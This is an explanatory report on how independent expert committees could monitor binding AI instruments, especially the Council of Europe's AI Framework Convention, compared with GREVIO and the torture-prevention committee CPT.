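# Independent expert committees for monitoring binding AI instruments and their effects on society

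## Who checks that states keep a treaty, and which AI instruments are binding

An independent expert committee is a standing group of specialists who judge whether states are complying with a treaty. Its members serve as individuals, not as delegates of their governments, though governments usually elect them. The United Nations has run such committees for its human rights treaties since 1970. The Council of Europe, a Strasbourg-based human rights organisation of 46 states, has several more.

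Governments have begun to accept legally binding obligations on artificial intelligence (AI). Somebody has to check whether each government meets them and find out how AI is affecting work, public services, elections and equality. Expert committees have long experience of checking governments, but it is much less clear whether they could also track changes in a whole society.

### Binding and voluntary instruments

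An instrument is binding if the states that agreed to it intended to create legal rights and duties, according to the glossary of treaty terms from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property. An instrument's title says little about whether it is binding. Governments often use the word "declaration" to signal that they did not intend to create legal duties, but the 1984 Joint Declaration between Britain and China on Hong Kong is a binding treaty.

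The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and the EU's AI Act are both binding. The Convention, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius, obliges the states that ratify it, and the European Union if it joins, to keep public authorities' use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also address the risks from private companies, but each can choose how. The AI Act obliges companies and public bodies that supply or use AI systems in the EU to meet requirements that grow stricter with the risk.

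The AI Act is not a treaty. It is an EU regulation, so it applies in every member state without ratification, and regulators and courts stand behind it. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, according to the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2025), and its rules on AI models became enforceable two years later, as reported in Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026)

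Most of what governments have agreed about AI is voluntary. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) cites a count of more than 1,300 AI policies by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, and notes that the vast majority are not binding. The best known are the OECD's own AI Principles, which its 38 members, ten other states and the EU have adopted, and the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence from UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, which applies to all 194 UNESCO members. Hoxtell classes such texts as soft law, which carries some moral weight but has no enforcement behind it.

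Voluntary texts attract more governments than binding ones. In late October 2026, the Dutch government's treaty register on Overheid.nl listed 21 signatories and one ratification for the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*.

An instrument can be binding without being clear about how compliance will be checked. The International Organization for Migration's *United Nations monitoring mechanisms* points out that monitoring arrangements exist for some soft law as well as for treaties. A voluntary instrument can therefore come with regular reporting.

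### How a treaty comes to bind a state

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out when a treaty binds a state. A large multilateral treaty normally becomes law for a state in three steps.

Where a treaty requires ratification, a government representative's signature does not yet bind the state to the treaty's duties. Until the state makes clear that it does not intend to join, however, it must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. Japan, which signed the AI convention in February 2025, is in this position.

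Next the state ratifies the treaty, formally telling the other states that it consents to the treaty's duties. WIPO explains that the gap between signing and ratifying gives a government time to win approval at home and pass any legislation the treaty needs. The gap can last indefinitely, because nothing forces a signatory to ratify.

Finally the treaty enters into force, usually once a fixed number of states have ratified and a waiting period has run out. Only then does a state that has ratified become a Party, with duties that it must perform. The AI convention needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and then a wait of a little over three months. The EU has ratified, so it has given its consent, but it has no treaty in force to perform. (The Council of Europe already lists the EU under "Parties" on its website. Many treaty registers use the word in this looser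 way.)

Under the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a non-party state without its consent, so the AI convention does not bind China, which has not signed it. The convention also does not bind companies directly. It affects a software firm in a Party's territory only through that country's laws and regulators.

### Why a treaty without a court needs reports

The central rule of the Vienna Convention is that "every treaty in force is binding upon the parties to it", and a Party cannot use its national law to excuse a failure to comply. The Vienna Convention does not create a body to enforce this rule, but some treaties have a court. For example, a person who believes that a government has violated the European Convention on Human Rights can take that government to the European Court of Human Rights after trying the national courts. The AI convention does not set up its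 own court. If two Parties disagree about what it means, they must settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful means that both accept.

Disputes between Parties are a poor way to enforce promises about how a state treats its own people. When a state breaks a trade agreement, exporters abroad lose money and press their own governments to complain. But other governments lose nothing if a state uses software to treat its own benefit claimants unfairly, so they have little reason to start a dispute. They may also use similar software themselves.

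Human rights treaties rely on reporting and review. Each Party reports in writing on how it has carried out its duties, and someone else reads the report, asks questions and publishes a response. A country that becomes legally bound by one of the UN human rights treaties also agrees to monitoring by that treaty's committee, according to *What do they do?*, a guide from the United Nations Development Group (UNDG). The committee can then recommend further action (United Nations, 2018).

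Reviewers' recommendations cannot be enforced like court judgments. When they work, they do so through publicity, domestic critics who quote them, and governments' knowledge that the same reviewers will ask again in a few years. The method also has a flaw, which is that the government under review writes the main piece of evidence. Much therefore depends on who reviews the government's report and what other sources they can consult.

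### Four kinds of overseer

A **Conference of the Parties** is a meeting of government representatives who review how a treaty is working. The AI convention provides for one, where officials of the states that have ratified it will be able to make recommendations and hold public hearings.

**An independent expert committee** reviews the same states, but its members do not speak for governments. According to UN Nepal, representatives of the Parties elect the members of the UN treaty committees, taking geographic balance into account, and the members act in their individual capacity. GREVIO, the Council of Europe's group of experts on violence against women, is a European example. It published an evaluation of Ukraine in September 2026. According to the announcement in the Council of Europe's *Ukraine* (2026), GREVIO credits the country with measures that protect women better and also discusses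 the difficulties caused by Russia's war.

**An assessment panel** reports on the state of knowledge and does not judge individual countries. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, assesses the research on warming but does not judge whether Canada has kept its climate promises. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination's *United Nations system white paper on artificial intelligence governance* (2024) credits scientific assessments by independent experts with adding legitimacy to an issue and helping governments agree on what to do. It treats monitoring and enforcement as a separate function.

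**A national oversight body** works within one country, under its law. A data protection authority such as the French CNIL can inspect how an organisation handles personal data and order it to change its practice. The AI convention requires every Party to have at least one independent body that oversees domestic compliance.

### What each could find out about one welfare office

Suppose a country has ratified an AI treaty with duties on discrimination, complaints and oversight. Its welfare office pays benefits to 500,000 households and uses an AI system to flag possible fraud. The system flags 10,000 households a year. The office stops their payments at once, then investigates and finds fraud in 1,000 cases. The other 9,000 households did nothing wrong and went without money for two months. Immigrant households make up a fifth of all claimants but half of those flagged, so an immigrant household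 is four times as likely to lose its payments as any other.

The national oversight body is best placed to discover this. It can demand the office's records, calculate the flag rate for each group and question the staff who act on the flags. But it has to know that there is something to look for, and many such bodies depend heavily on complaints. A mother whose payment stops does not know that software picked her out, or that it picks out her neighbours too. The equality committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE) has warned that AI can make discrimination "more systematic, faster, less visible and more difficult to challenge". The oversight body also applies existing national law, so if a statute allows the office to stop payments on suspicion, the inspectors may have to conclude that most of the 9,000 suspensions were lawful.

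The Conference of the Parties would start from the government's report, which might accurately describe a new law on automated decisions, a supervisory authority and a complaints procedure. Delegates could compare it with other countries' reports and notice, for instance, that this country gives claimants no right to an explanation. They would learn about the 9,000 households only if the government volunteered the figure or a civil society group raised it at a hearing. Even then, a delegate whose own ministry is buying similar software might prefer not to pursue the matter.

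An independent expert committee would read the government's report alongside shadow reports from outside groups. A legal aid charity, for example, might supply 300 case files. The committee could then ask the ministry for flag rates by group and, if the treaty allows visits, talk to claimants and staff. It could publicly conclude that the state has breached its duty not to discriminate, which diplomats would be slow to do. But it usually cannot seize the software or order the office to restore anyone's payments. If the office never recorded who was an immigrant, the committee cannot calculate the disparity. It might return only after several years, long after the office has replaced the system.

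Very many public bodies use AI, which makes inspection harder. The UN Chief Executives Board for Coordination cautions against copying the inspection models of civil aviation, shipping or nuclear energy without allowing for how decentralised AI systems are. A nuclear inspectorate can keep a list of reactors, but no committee could examine every scoring system that town halls use. It would have to sample them, or rely on others to tell it where to look.

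An assessment panel would instead collect studies of fraud detection in many countries. It might report that such systems tend to flag immigrants and single parents too often, that families fall into debt after a suspension, and that the evidence on debt is weaker than the evidence on flagging. A government choosing a system would want to know this. But the panel would not say whether this state had broken the treaty, and it would not know that anything was wrong at this office if no researcher had studied it.

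### Compliance and effects on society

This example involves both judging whether a Party met its duties and finding out how AI is affecting society, two tasks that people often confuse.

A state can comply with a treaty while harm grows. Suppose the government in the example corrects the disparity, tells claimants about the software, opens an appeals office and reports on time. The welfare office then extends the system to housing and disability benefits, and wrongful suspensions rise from 9,000 to 20,000 a year. Few people appeal, because they cannot manage without the money for as long as an appeal takes. The government could still appear compliant, because many duties in the AI convention are duties to "adopt or maintain measures", which a Party can largely meet by having the measures in place. A demanding committee could reasonably answer that an appeal is not an effective remedy if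 claimants cannot manage without the money while they wait. It would have a much weaker case about the caseworkers who lost their jobs to the software, because the convention mentions employment only in its preamble, which encourages states to consider such wider effects but creates no duty to do so.

A breach can also leave no one measurably worse off, as when a government sends its report a year late, or an office's chatbot gives claimants correct answers without telling them that it is a machine. Such breaches still matter, because reports and notices are how people discover harm later. But counting them would be a very poor measure of how a society is faring.

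The two tasks also need different evidence. To judge compliance, a reviewer compares what a state did with what the treaty requires, mostly using laws, records and interviews. To measure an effect, a researcher has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the AI system. If evictions rose by five per cent in the year after the welfare office switched its software on, higher rents might explain some or all of the increase. Separating the causes would require, for example, figures from towns that received the software a year later. A dozen part-time lawyers would need statisticians with access to data to do this work.

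Checking compliance and monitoring AI's effects on society overlap in one place. The AI convention obliges Parties to adopt measures for managing the risks of AI, including monitoring for adverse impacts on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A reviewer who asks the government how many households wrongly lost their payments is therefore checking compliance, and the answer, if the government has one, is also evidence about AI's effects on society.

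## The Council of Europe AI convention: review by governments, with an opening for experts

The AI convention that the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature will make each government answer to other governments. Chapter VII creates a Conference of the Parties and obliges each Party to report to it, exchange information and have a domestic oversight body. The chapter does not create an expert committee, but one sentence, Article 23(6), lets the Parties ask for expert help later. The prospects for independent monitoring depend heavily on how they use this provision.

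The Council of Europe (2024) also published an explanatory report, in which the drafters comment on the treaty article by article. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but government lawyers will probably consult it often because much of the treaty's wording is very general.

### What the Conference of the Parties may do

Every Party sends representatives to the Conference and takes part on equal terms. Under Article 23, they look for problems in how the treaty works, consider amendments, make recommendations about its interpretation and application, and exchange information on legal, policy and technological developments. They also work with outside groups, through public hearings if necessary, and help Parties settle disputes amicably.

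The strongest judgment the Conference can make is a recommendation, which is not binding. The drafters describe it as a joint opinion of the Parties that each should consider in good faith. A government can therefore reject a recommendation after considering it seriously without breaking the treaty.

Article 23 leaves open whether the Conference may assess countries one by one. Thórhildur Sunna Ævarsdóttir, an Icelandic member of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), examined the draft for her colleagues and would have preferred an explicit power to review or monitor. She argued in PACE's *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that the Conference does not need one, because it may identify problems and make specific recommendations about how the treaty applies. That reading seems fair, since it is hard to find problems in a treaty's application without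 looking at how particular states apply it. But a reluctant Party could answer that Article 23 only provides for the Parties to "consult", and that the Conference should give only general advice, for example about complaints procedures.

The treaty obliges the Parties to consult periodically but sets no schedule for meetings. The Secretary General of the Council of Europe calls a meeting whenever necessary, and must do so at the request of a majority of the Parties or of the Committee of Ministers, the organisation's decision-making body, in which all 46 member governments sit. One passage of the explanatory report allows a meeting only on such a request, but the treaty's own wording should prevail.

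The chapter's only penalty is unrelated to AI. If the Council of Europe expels a state for seriously violating its basic principles, the Conference may restrict that state's part in its work, but the Conference has no comparable power over a Party that misuses AI or never sends a report.

### The report due within two years

Article 24 requires each Party to report within two years of becoming a Party, and "periodically" after that. The report must describe what the Party has done to apply the treaty to public authorities and to deal with risks from private companies. The Conference decides the format and process.

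Article 24 requires Parties to report on their activities but does not mention results, so a report could leave out the 9,000 households that wrongly lost their payments. But the Conference designs the form and could ask for that number. It could also ask which public services use AI to make decisions about people, how many complaints they received and how many they upheld. If it asks only for a list of laws, Parties will send only that. Article 24 does not require Parties to publish their reports or the Conference to reply to them.

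The part about private companies will be harder to review, because each Party chooses its own standard. When it signs or ratifies, a Party must declare whether it will apply the treaty's principles to companies directly or take "other appropriate measures". The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* reproduces three such declarations. The EU will apply the principles through its AI Act. Norway promises to apply them but doesn't name a law. Ukraine has chosen other appropriate measures without specifying them.

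Once Norway and Ukraine are both Parties, a reviewer could ask Norway whether a firm selling recruitment software in Oslo meets the treaty's principles on transparency and discrimination. If the firm sold the same software in Kyiv, the reviewer would first have to find out which measures the Ukrainian government had in mind. Ævarsdóttir criticised this system as "à la carte" and saw the reporting duty as partial compensation for it. She hoped that reports and peer pressure would gradually bring reluctant governments closer to full coverage. This could happen without a change to the treaty, because a Party can amend its declaration at any time.

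A Party need not apply the convention to AI activities that protect its national security interests, and national defence falls outside the treaty altogether. As PACE noted, governments do not have to report on their use of the security exemption. The treaty covers ordinary police work unless national security is at stake, but the government is the first to decide whether it is. If it decided that a system for screening travellers was a security matter, it could leave the system out of its report, and the other Parties might never learn that the system existed.

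### Oversight bodies at home

Between reports, the national oversight bodies will do most of the checking. Article 26 requires them to be independent and impartial, and obliges each Party to give them the powers, expertise and resources they need. A Party can use existing bodies, such as a data protection authority, an equality body or a national human rights institution. If several bodies share the work, the Party has to help them cooperate where practicable.

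The drafters took a flexible view of independence. In the explanatory report, the Council of Europe asks for oversight to have a "sufficient degree of distance" from the relevant people in government and parliament, but accepts that a Party might place it inside the government bodies that assess or supervise AI.

Suppose the welfare ministry appoints its own audit unit. The unit's staff know the software and could obtain the flag rates in an afternoon, while an outside regulator might need months. But the head of the unit works for the minister who bought the system. If she can publish her findings without permission and cannot be dismissed for them, the arrangement might work well. If the minister can block publication or dismiss her, she is unlikely to report that the ministry has been discriminating against immigrants. The treaty leaves the government to judge whether the unit is independent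 enough, and the Conference would depend mainly on the government's description of it.

Article 26 also gives these bodies no duty to send their findings to the Conference and no right to speak there. Their task is to oversee the treaty's obligations "as given effect by the Parties", which in practice will usually mean national law. A regulator could therefore do its job properly and never consider whether the national law falls short of the treaty. Only the Conference can consider that question, and it consists of the governments that proposed those laws.

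### Where effects on society come in

The treaty mentions AI's wider effects in several places, none of which requires anyone to measure them. The preamble mentions employment and encourages states to consider health and the environment. Under Article 19, each Party must "seek to ensure" that important questions about AI receive public discussion and consultation, as appropriate, in light of their social, economic and environmental implications. The drafters suggest methods such as surveys, citizen juries and expert panels. A government could meet this duty by holding a good debate about AI and jobs without collecting any employment data.

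Article 25 goes a little further by obliging Parties to exchange useful information, as appropriate, about aspects of AI that may significantly affect human rights, democracy or the rule of law, for better or worse. This covers findings by researchers and companies as well as government actions. A study of fake videos in an election campaign would clearly qualify, but a study of falling wages among translators probably would not unless someone could tie it to a legally protected right.

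The explanatory report could also help widen the Conference's agenda. Under the treaty, the Conference exchanges information on significant "legal, policy or technological developments". Paragraph 132(d) of the report restates this task and adds the word "societal". A word in a commentary cannot create a duty, but a delegate could cite it to defend discussing unemployment if another delegate objected.

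### How independent oversight was lost on the way

The Parliamentary Assembly, whose members come from the national parliaments, originally asked for more than this. In October 2020 it called for a binding AI instrument with an "independent and proactive oversight mechanism" that would guarantee compliance. That could mean a national regulator or an international committee, but hardly a meeting of governments.

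CAHAI, the committee that did the preparatory work for the treaty, instead chose a "committee of the parties" in its final paper of December 2021. This body would be made up of the states that joined the treaty. CAHAI's successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence, negotiated the treaty between April 2022 and March 2024 and kept that basic design.

The negotiations were more open than many. By the drafters' count, 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. But only potential Parties could enter the drafting group, where negotiators made some of the last compromises. The governments to be monitored under the treaty therefore had the final say on how that monitoring would work. Ævarsdóttir, who could attend the plenary meetings but not the drafting group, complained in PACE's report that the plenary received some of the final wording too late for any meaningful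 debate.

In a statement on 14 March 2024, just after the talks ended, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, which had observer status, criticised the absence of "sufficiently robust and independent oversight mechanisms", both at the Council of Europe and within countries. Equinet, the network of European equality bodies, raised similar concerns the next day. Both networks represent bodies that might do the national oversight themselves, so they had an interest in stronger powers, but they also know from experience what an oversight body cannot do without such powers.

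In April 2024 the Assembly's legal affairs committee proposed two amendments on oversight. The first would have given national bodies powers to investigate and to act on complaints, and required them to report periodically. The second would have invited national parliaments to help review the treaty's implementation and the Assembly to take stock of it regularly. Ævarsdóttir took the second idea from the Council of Europe's convention on violence against women but left out that convention's expert committee, so even the Assembly's list of improvements no longer included an independent international monitor.

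The Assembly backed the draft treaty unanimously on 18 April 2024, according to Agence Europe's *Parliamentary Assembly of Council of Europe votes in favour*. The Committee of Ministers adopted the convention a month later, and neither amendment on oversight appears in the final text. The negotiators did keep the reporting duty, the requirement that national bodies act independently, and Article 23(6) on expertise. Late in the talks, they also gave the Conference 12 months to adopt its rules of procedure.

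Jan Kleijssen, a former Council of Europe director, thought the draft fell short of the high expectations CAHAI had raised, but he saw promise in the Conference. He pointed out that committees under the organisation's data protection and cybercrime conventions had helped turn those treaties into global benchmarks. The comparison is only partly encouraging. Governments have a direct interest in whether other Parties apply the cybercrime convention, because police forces need each other's help to catch criminals who operate across borders, but few have a similar interest in how another country treats its benefit claimants.

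The Assembly made different requests in a later resolution, *Protecting democracy from disruptions caused by artificial intelligence* (24 June 2026). It urged states to ratify the convention and to coordinate more closely so that they apply it coherently. It also called on all states worldwide to consider a new multilateral body to oversee AI, encouraged national parliaments to set up AI committees, and asked governments to fund research into AI's effects on democratic institutions, energy and society. It did not ask for an expert committee under the convention, although that would have been a much smaller request than a new world body, and one that European governments could largely grant by themselves.

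### Four legal routes to an expert committee

The convention does not forbid an expert committee. Parties that want one could set it up in four ways, though the easier ways generally lead to a weaker committee.

The Conference could start with its rules of procedure. The drafters wanted these rules to ensure effective follow-up, and the Conference could reasonably conclude that this requires outside help. It could appoint independent experts to read each report and draft questions for the government. It could also accept shadow reports, hold hearings on them and publish everything it receives. But it has to adopt the rules by consensus, which means that no Party maintains an objection, so a single government could block all of these measures. The rules also cannot create new duties, so the welfare ministry could refuse if the experts asked for its flag rates by ethnic group.

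The first Parties will have unusual influence over the procedure, because states that ratify after the Conference has adopted its rules will join one that others designed. Governments that want to secure or prevent independent review therefore have a reason to ratify early.

Article 23(6) could give the experts a more secure role. It lets the Conference suggest to the Committee of Ministers "appropriate ways to engage relevant expertise" to help Parties put the treaty into practice. The drafters explain in the Council of Europe's commentary that they included this provision because the subject is so technical. It could lead to a single consultant's study or to a standing committee of a dozen people with fixed terms, conflict-of-interest rules, a budget and a small staff, and the text does not favour either.

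The Committee of Ministers would decide. All 46 member governments of the Council of Europe sit on it, including those that have not joined the convention. A Party from outside the organisation, such as Canada if it ratified, would have no seat. Funding would also matter. The Council of Europe's ordinary budget covers its members' share of the Conference's costs, and each outside Party pays a contribution agreed with the Committee of Ministers.

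A committee created in this way could analyse reports, gather evidence from charities and researchers, and publish its conclusions if its mandate allowed. It could visit the welfare office if the government invited it, but it could not insist on a visit or demand documents, because the Parties did not agree to allow visits or provide documents when they ratified the convention. Its conclusions would be advice to the Conference, which could adopt them as recommendations or ignore them.

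An amendment to the treaty could supply the missing powers by establishing an elected committee, obliging Parties to answer its questions and giving it access to public bodies. Any Party, the Conference or the Committee of Ministers can propose an amendment. The Committee of Ministers must then approve it, and every Party must accept it before it takes effect, so each ratification adds another Party that could block it. The drafters intended this procedure mainly for minor procedural and technical changes and expected major ones to be made through an amending protocol.

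A protocol is a separate treaty attached to an existing one. The convention's preamble already mentions the possibility of further instruments to supplement it. States could therefore negotiate an additional protocol that creates a strong committee, with compulsory visits if they wish, for the states that ratify it. A reluctant Party could not stop the others from going ahead, but the committee would have no authority over it. An amending protocol would aim to change the convention itself, but it too would need ratifications, and a state that did not ratify it would keep its old obligations. Either kind could take years to negotiate and several more to enter into force.

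The Conference could combine these routes by starting with outside experts under its rules, then asking the Committee of Ministers to turn them into a standing committee, and leaving compulsory powers to a later protocol. By then governments would have some experience of how the experts behaved, but they might also have grown used to a committee they could ignore.

### Ratifications and a possible timetable

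None of this can begin until the treaty enters into force. The European Parliament gave its consent on 11 March 2026 by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Parliament, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). On 23 October 2026, this was still the only ratification listed in the Dutch Treaty Database.

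At least three of the four ratifications still missing must come from member states of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not one. Fifteen member states have signed, including the United Kingdom, Switzerland, Norway and Ukraine. None of the EU's 27 countries has signed separately.

In April 2026 Moldova, Canada and Israel reported that they were working to speed up ratification, according to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026). If all three ratified, the treaty would have four ratifications but would still not enter into force. Three are required from Council of Europe member states, and only Moldova's would count, so two more members would have to ratify.

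If the last ratification the treaty needs arrives on 15 March 2027, the three-month waiting period ends on 15 June, and the treaty enters into force on the first day of the following month, 1 July 2027. The Conference would have until 1 July 2028 to adopt its rules of procedure. The first Parties would have to report by 1 July 2029, three years after the EU ratified and nearly five after the treaty opened for signature. A country that ratified on 10 January 2028 would become a Party on 1 May 2028 and have to report by 1 May 2030.

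On this timetable, governments would have at least a year to write their reports after the Conference settled the format, but experts would have less time. If the Conference sent a proposal under Article 23(6) in July 2028 and the Committee of Ministers took nine months to act on it, a new committee would start work in April 2029, three months before the first reports were due. With a longer delay, governments would review the first round alone.

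### The caretaker committee

The Committee of Ministers set up the Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies (CDNET) for 2026 and 2027. Under the Council of Europe's *Terms of reference of the Steering Committee* (2025), CDNET acts as custodian of the convention until the Conference exists, which mainly means that it follows and promotes signatures and ratifications. It has no mandate to judge whether a state complies, and no state is yet required to report to it.

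CDNET has plenty of expertise, but it is not an independent expert committee. According to the Council of Europe's *Steering Committee for New and Emerging Digital Technologies*, governments choose the members, who should have recognised expertise in digital governance and who represent their states. The full committee plans to meet twice a year, for three days each time. CDNET is developing HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing an AI system's risks, and preparing a study of trends in the use of AI that raise concerns about rights and democracy. The study is due by the end of June 2027 and could give the Conference a useful starting point on AI's effects on society.

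CDNET's first meeting, in April 2026, also gave an early indication of how governments may treat outside organisations. The committee admitted 34 organisations as observers, including the European Trade Union Confederation and the human rights and equality networks that had criticised the treaty. Türkiye objected to one more, the International Network Against Cyber Hate, and the committee at first accepted the objection. The next day it reopened the case at the request of the Netherlands, could not agree unanimously on whether to refer it to the Committee of Ministers, and postponed the decision until June. A government's objection could similarly block or delay a charity's shadow report to the Conference, unless the rules of procedure protected the charity's right to submit one.

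CDNET's mandate ends on 31 December 2027. If the treaty enters into force in July of that year, the Conference can take over in time. If ratifications come more slowly, the Committee of Ministers will have to extend the mandate or assign CDNET's role to another body.

### Would stricter disclosure keep states out?

Governments can argue that a more demanding system would discourage states from ratifying the treaty, since ratification is voluntary and some may not want outsiders to examine their software, contracts and error rates. A ministry may have promised to protect a supplier's trade secrets. Fraudsters might learn to avoid detection if they knew what triggers a flag. Ministers may also fear bad publicity. The treaty needs five ratifications to enter into force and has only one so far, so putting off even one state could delay it.

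The negotiations partly support this argument. Several states would not accept equal coverage of public bodies and companies, and the others gave way to keep them involved. PACE regretted the result but accepted that flexible wording makes it easier for states with different legal and political traditions to join.

Critics of this leniency can reply that it has not led to many ratifications. Governments obtained a treaty with a broad security exemption, freedom to choose their own measures for companies, no duty to publish reports and no expert committee. More than two years after it opened for signature, only the EU had ratified it. This counts against the idea that weak monitoring brings governments in quickly, though it does not prove that a stricter treaty would have done as well, since parliaments are slow and some states may be waiting for others. Most Council of Europe members have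 joined the convention on violence against women, even though it has an expert committee.

Negotiators can also accommodate a reluctant state without lowering the standard for everyone. In an open letter during the talks, critics told the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, that a country with a legal difficulty should seek an exception for itself and let the others keep their safeguards. The letter was about the treaty's scope, but the same reasoning applies to disclosure. An additional protocol would allow this, because a state could join the convention without joining the protocol.

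Whether disclosure requirements deter a government from joining probably depends on what it has to disclose. Compulsory inspections or access to source code could well keep some states out. A requirement to report how many people an AI system flagged, how many of those flags were wrong and how many complaints succeeded seems less likely to deter many. Such figures reveal little about a supplier's software, and a committee could keep the more sensitive details confidential. The figures would have been enough to expose the problem at the welfare office, if the office had kept them.

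## Two Council of Europe expert committees: violence against women and the prevention of torture

The AI convention has no expert committee, but several earlier Council of Europe treaties do. GREVIO checks how governments carry out the Istanbul Convention, the 2011 treaty on violence against women, mostly by reading reports and holding meetings. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture (CPT) has much stronger powers. Its members visit prisons and police stations and talk to detainees in private.

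### How GREVIO works

Articles 66 to 70 of the Istanbul Convention divide monitoring between GREVIO, a group of experts, and the Committee of the Parties, which is made up of government representatives. Article 66, which appears in Lewik's *Group of experts on action against violence against women and domestic violence*, gives GREVIO 10 to 15 members. Governments nominate candidates, and the Committee of the Parties elects them for a four-year term, renewable once. The Committee must consider the balance of men and women, regions and professions. No two members may come from the same country, and all must act in their individual capacity, independently and impartially.

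Governments therefore choose the people who will judge them. A member who hopes for a second term has some reason not to annoy those governments, but members can serve only two terms, so that reason disappears once they are re-elected.

An evaluation begins with a questionnaire, which the government answers in a written report. GREVIO also takes evidence from charities, human rights institutions and other international bodies. A country visit is now an ordinary step in a first evaluation, although a summary of the rules by LSE, the London university, says GREVIO may arrange one if the written information is insufficient. GREVIO then sends the government a draft and considers its comments. It publishes the final report together with any reply from the government, which cannot stop publication.

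If GREVIO receives reliable information about a situation that needs immediate attention to prevent or limit serious violations, it may ask the government for an urgent special report. It may also appoint one or more members to conduct an inquiry. According to Lewik's *Procedure*, Article 68 allows a visit during the inquiry only with the government's consent.

Article 69 lets GREVIO issue general recommendations to all Parties on how to apply the treaty. GREVIO used its first, in 2021, to explain how the treaty, which barely mentions technology, covers online harassment and stalking through phones and tracking devices. An AI committee would probably need this power often, because AI systems will change much faster than governments can amend an AI treaty.

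GREVIO's findings are not binding. The Committee of the Parties may turn them into recommendations to the government concerned and set a date for it to report back. The diplomats on this committee decide how much pressure to put on the government, but they take no part in establishing the facts.

### Ukraine's evaluation, from questionnaire to report

Ukraine ratified the Istanbul Convention on 18 July 2022, five months into Russia's full-scale invasion. According to GREVIO's *Baseline Evaluation Report Ukraine* (2026), GREVIO sent its questionnaire on 30 January 2023, and the government returned its report on 3 July, the deadline.

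Almost two years then passed before the visit. According to the Council of Europe, the government sent an update on 6 May 2025, and eight days later three members of GREVIO and two staff members arrived in Kyiv for three days of meetings with officials and civil society groups. GREVIO adopted its report on 2 July 2026 and published it on 4 September, three days after receiving the Government of Ukraine's *Comments submitted by Ukraine on GREVIO’s final report* (2026). The process took three years and seven months, probably partly because of the war.

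Besides the government's report, GREVIO had shadow reports from two Ukrainian organisations, JurFem and Women's Perspectives, and a joint one from five other groups. One of the five described its evidence in Women's Initiatives for Gender Justice's *GREVIO Report Launch*, saying that myths and stereotypes about victims still affected how the justice system handled cases, even though Ukraine had adopted a definition of rape based on consent. GREVIO likewise found that barriers limited the effect of the new definition, and asked for standard procedures to help prosecutors judge consent in context. A government report that only quoted the new law would not have shown this problem.

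GREVIO praised much of Ukraine's work, including about 700 mobile teams that bring social and psychological support to victims, particularly in rural areas. It also found serious gaps. Ukraine had not made stalking a crime, and prosecutors could pursue several kinds of violence only if the victim complained, which may deter victims from coming forward. Sentences were often no more than a fine and community service, and courts seldom restricted a violent parent's custody or visiting rights.

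GREVIO shows how urgent each proposal is by its choice of verb. It "urges" a government to act where it wants immediate action, "strongly encourages" it where a shortcoming needs fixing in the near future, "encourages" it where the matter can wait, and "invites" it to consider closing small gaps. This helps a ministry with little money decide where to start, but the grading is not always consistent. The summary of GREVIO's report on Ukraine lists the country's overlapping legal definitions of domestic violence among the issues needing urgent action, but in the relevant chapter GREVIO only "strongly encourages" the government to simplify them.

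GREVIO also told Ukraine to improve its data by collecting administrative figures on every form of violence the convention covers, making police and court records compatible, and surveying the population regularly. These requests have a clear legal basis because Article 11 of the Istanbul Convention deals specifically with data collection and research. The AI convention has no equivalent article, so a committee that asked a welfare office to record wrongful suspensions would have to derive the duty from more general wording about monitoring risks.

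Under Article 70, the Ukrainian government must now pass the report to parliament. GREVIO has also asked the government to translate the report and circulate it among ministries, judges and civil society groups. If the Committee of the Parties adopts recommendations, Ukraine will have to consider them and report back by any date the committee sets, though there is no fine for failing to act.

Much of the pressure will have to come from within Ukraine. La Strada-Ukraine, another of the five groups behind the joint submission, soon published its own account, *GREVIO's first report on Ukraine*, which stressed that legal protection did not always work in practice. The group can now quote an international body when it presses the government on problems it helped to document.

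### The torture committee's right to enter

The Council of Europe's *European Convention for the Prevention of Torture* (1987) requires every Party to let the CPT visit any place in its jurisdiction where a public authority is holding people, including prisons, psychiatric hospitals and immigration centres. The CPT does not have to wait for a government's report or ask permission to visit.

These visits are only partly unannounced, though people often describe them that way. The CPT must notify the government that it intends to come, but the treaty sets no minimum notice period and does not require it to name the places it will visit. After giving notice, it can go to any place of detention at any time. A minister may therefore know that a delegation is in the country while the officers at a particular police station do not know it is about to arrive.

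Inside, the members can move freely and interview detainees without staff present. They can also contact anyone else who may have useful information. The government must tell them where it is holding people and supply other information they need, including files, although the CPT must consider national law and professional ethics when it asks. Doctors on a delegation can therefore compare a prisoner's account of a beating with the medical record.

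A government can object to the time or place of a visit only in exceptional circumstances, on grounds of national defence, public safety, serious disorder, a person's medical condition or an urgent interrogation about a serious crime. It must then immediately discuss alternatives with the CPT, such as moving a detainee elsewhere for an interview. The treaty allows an objection to delay or redirect a visit, but not to keep the committee out permanently.

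The committee has one seat for each Party. Each country's delegation to the Parliamentary Assembly proposes three candidates, and the Committee of Ministers elects one of them for four years, with up to two further terms. Members do not need to be lawyers. In its commentary on the treaty, the Council of Europe recommends including people with experience of medicine and prison administration.

The CPT records what it finds and recommends improvements, but its recommendations are not binding. According to the same commentary, it is not a court and should not rule on whether a state has violated the ban on torture. A prison director therefore has less to fear from CPT visitors, who want improvements such as working alarm bells and more doctors, than from investigators building a case.

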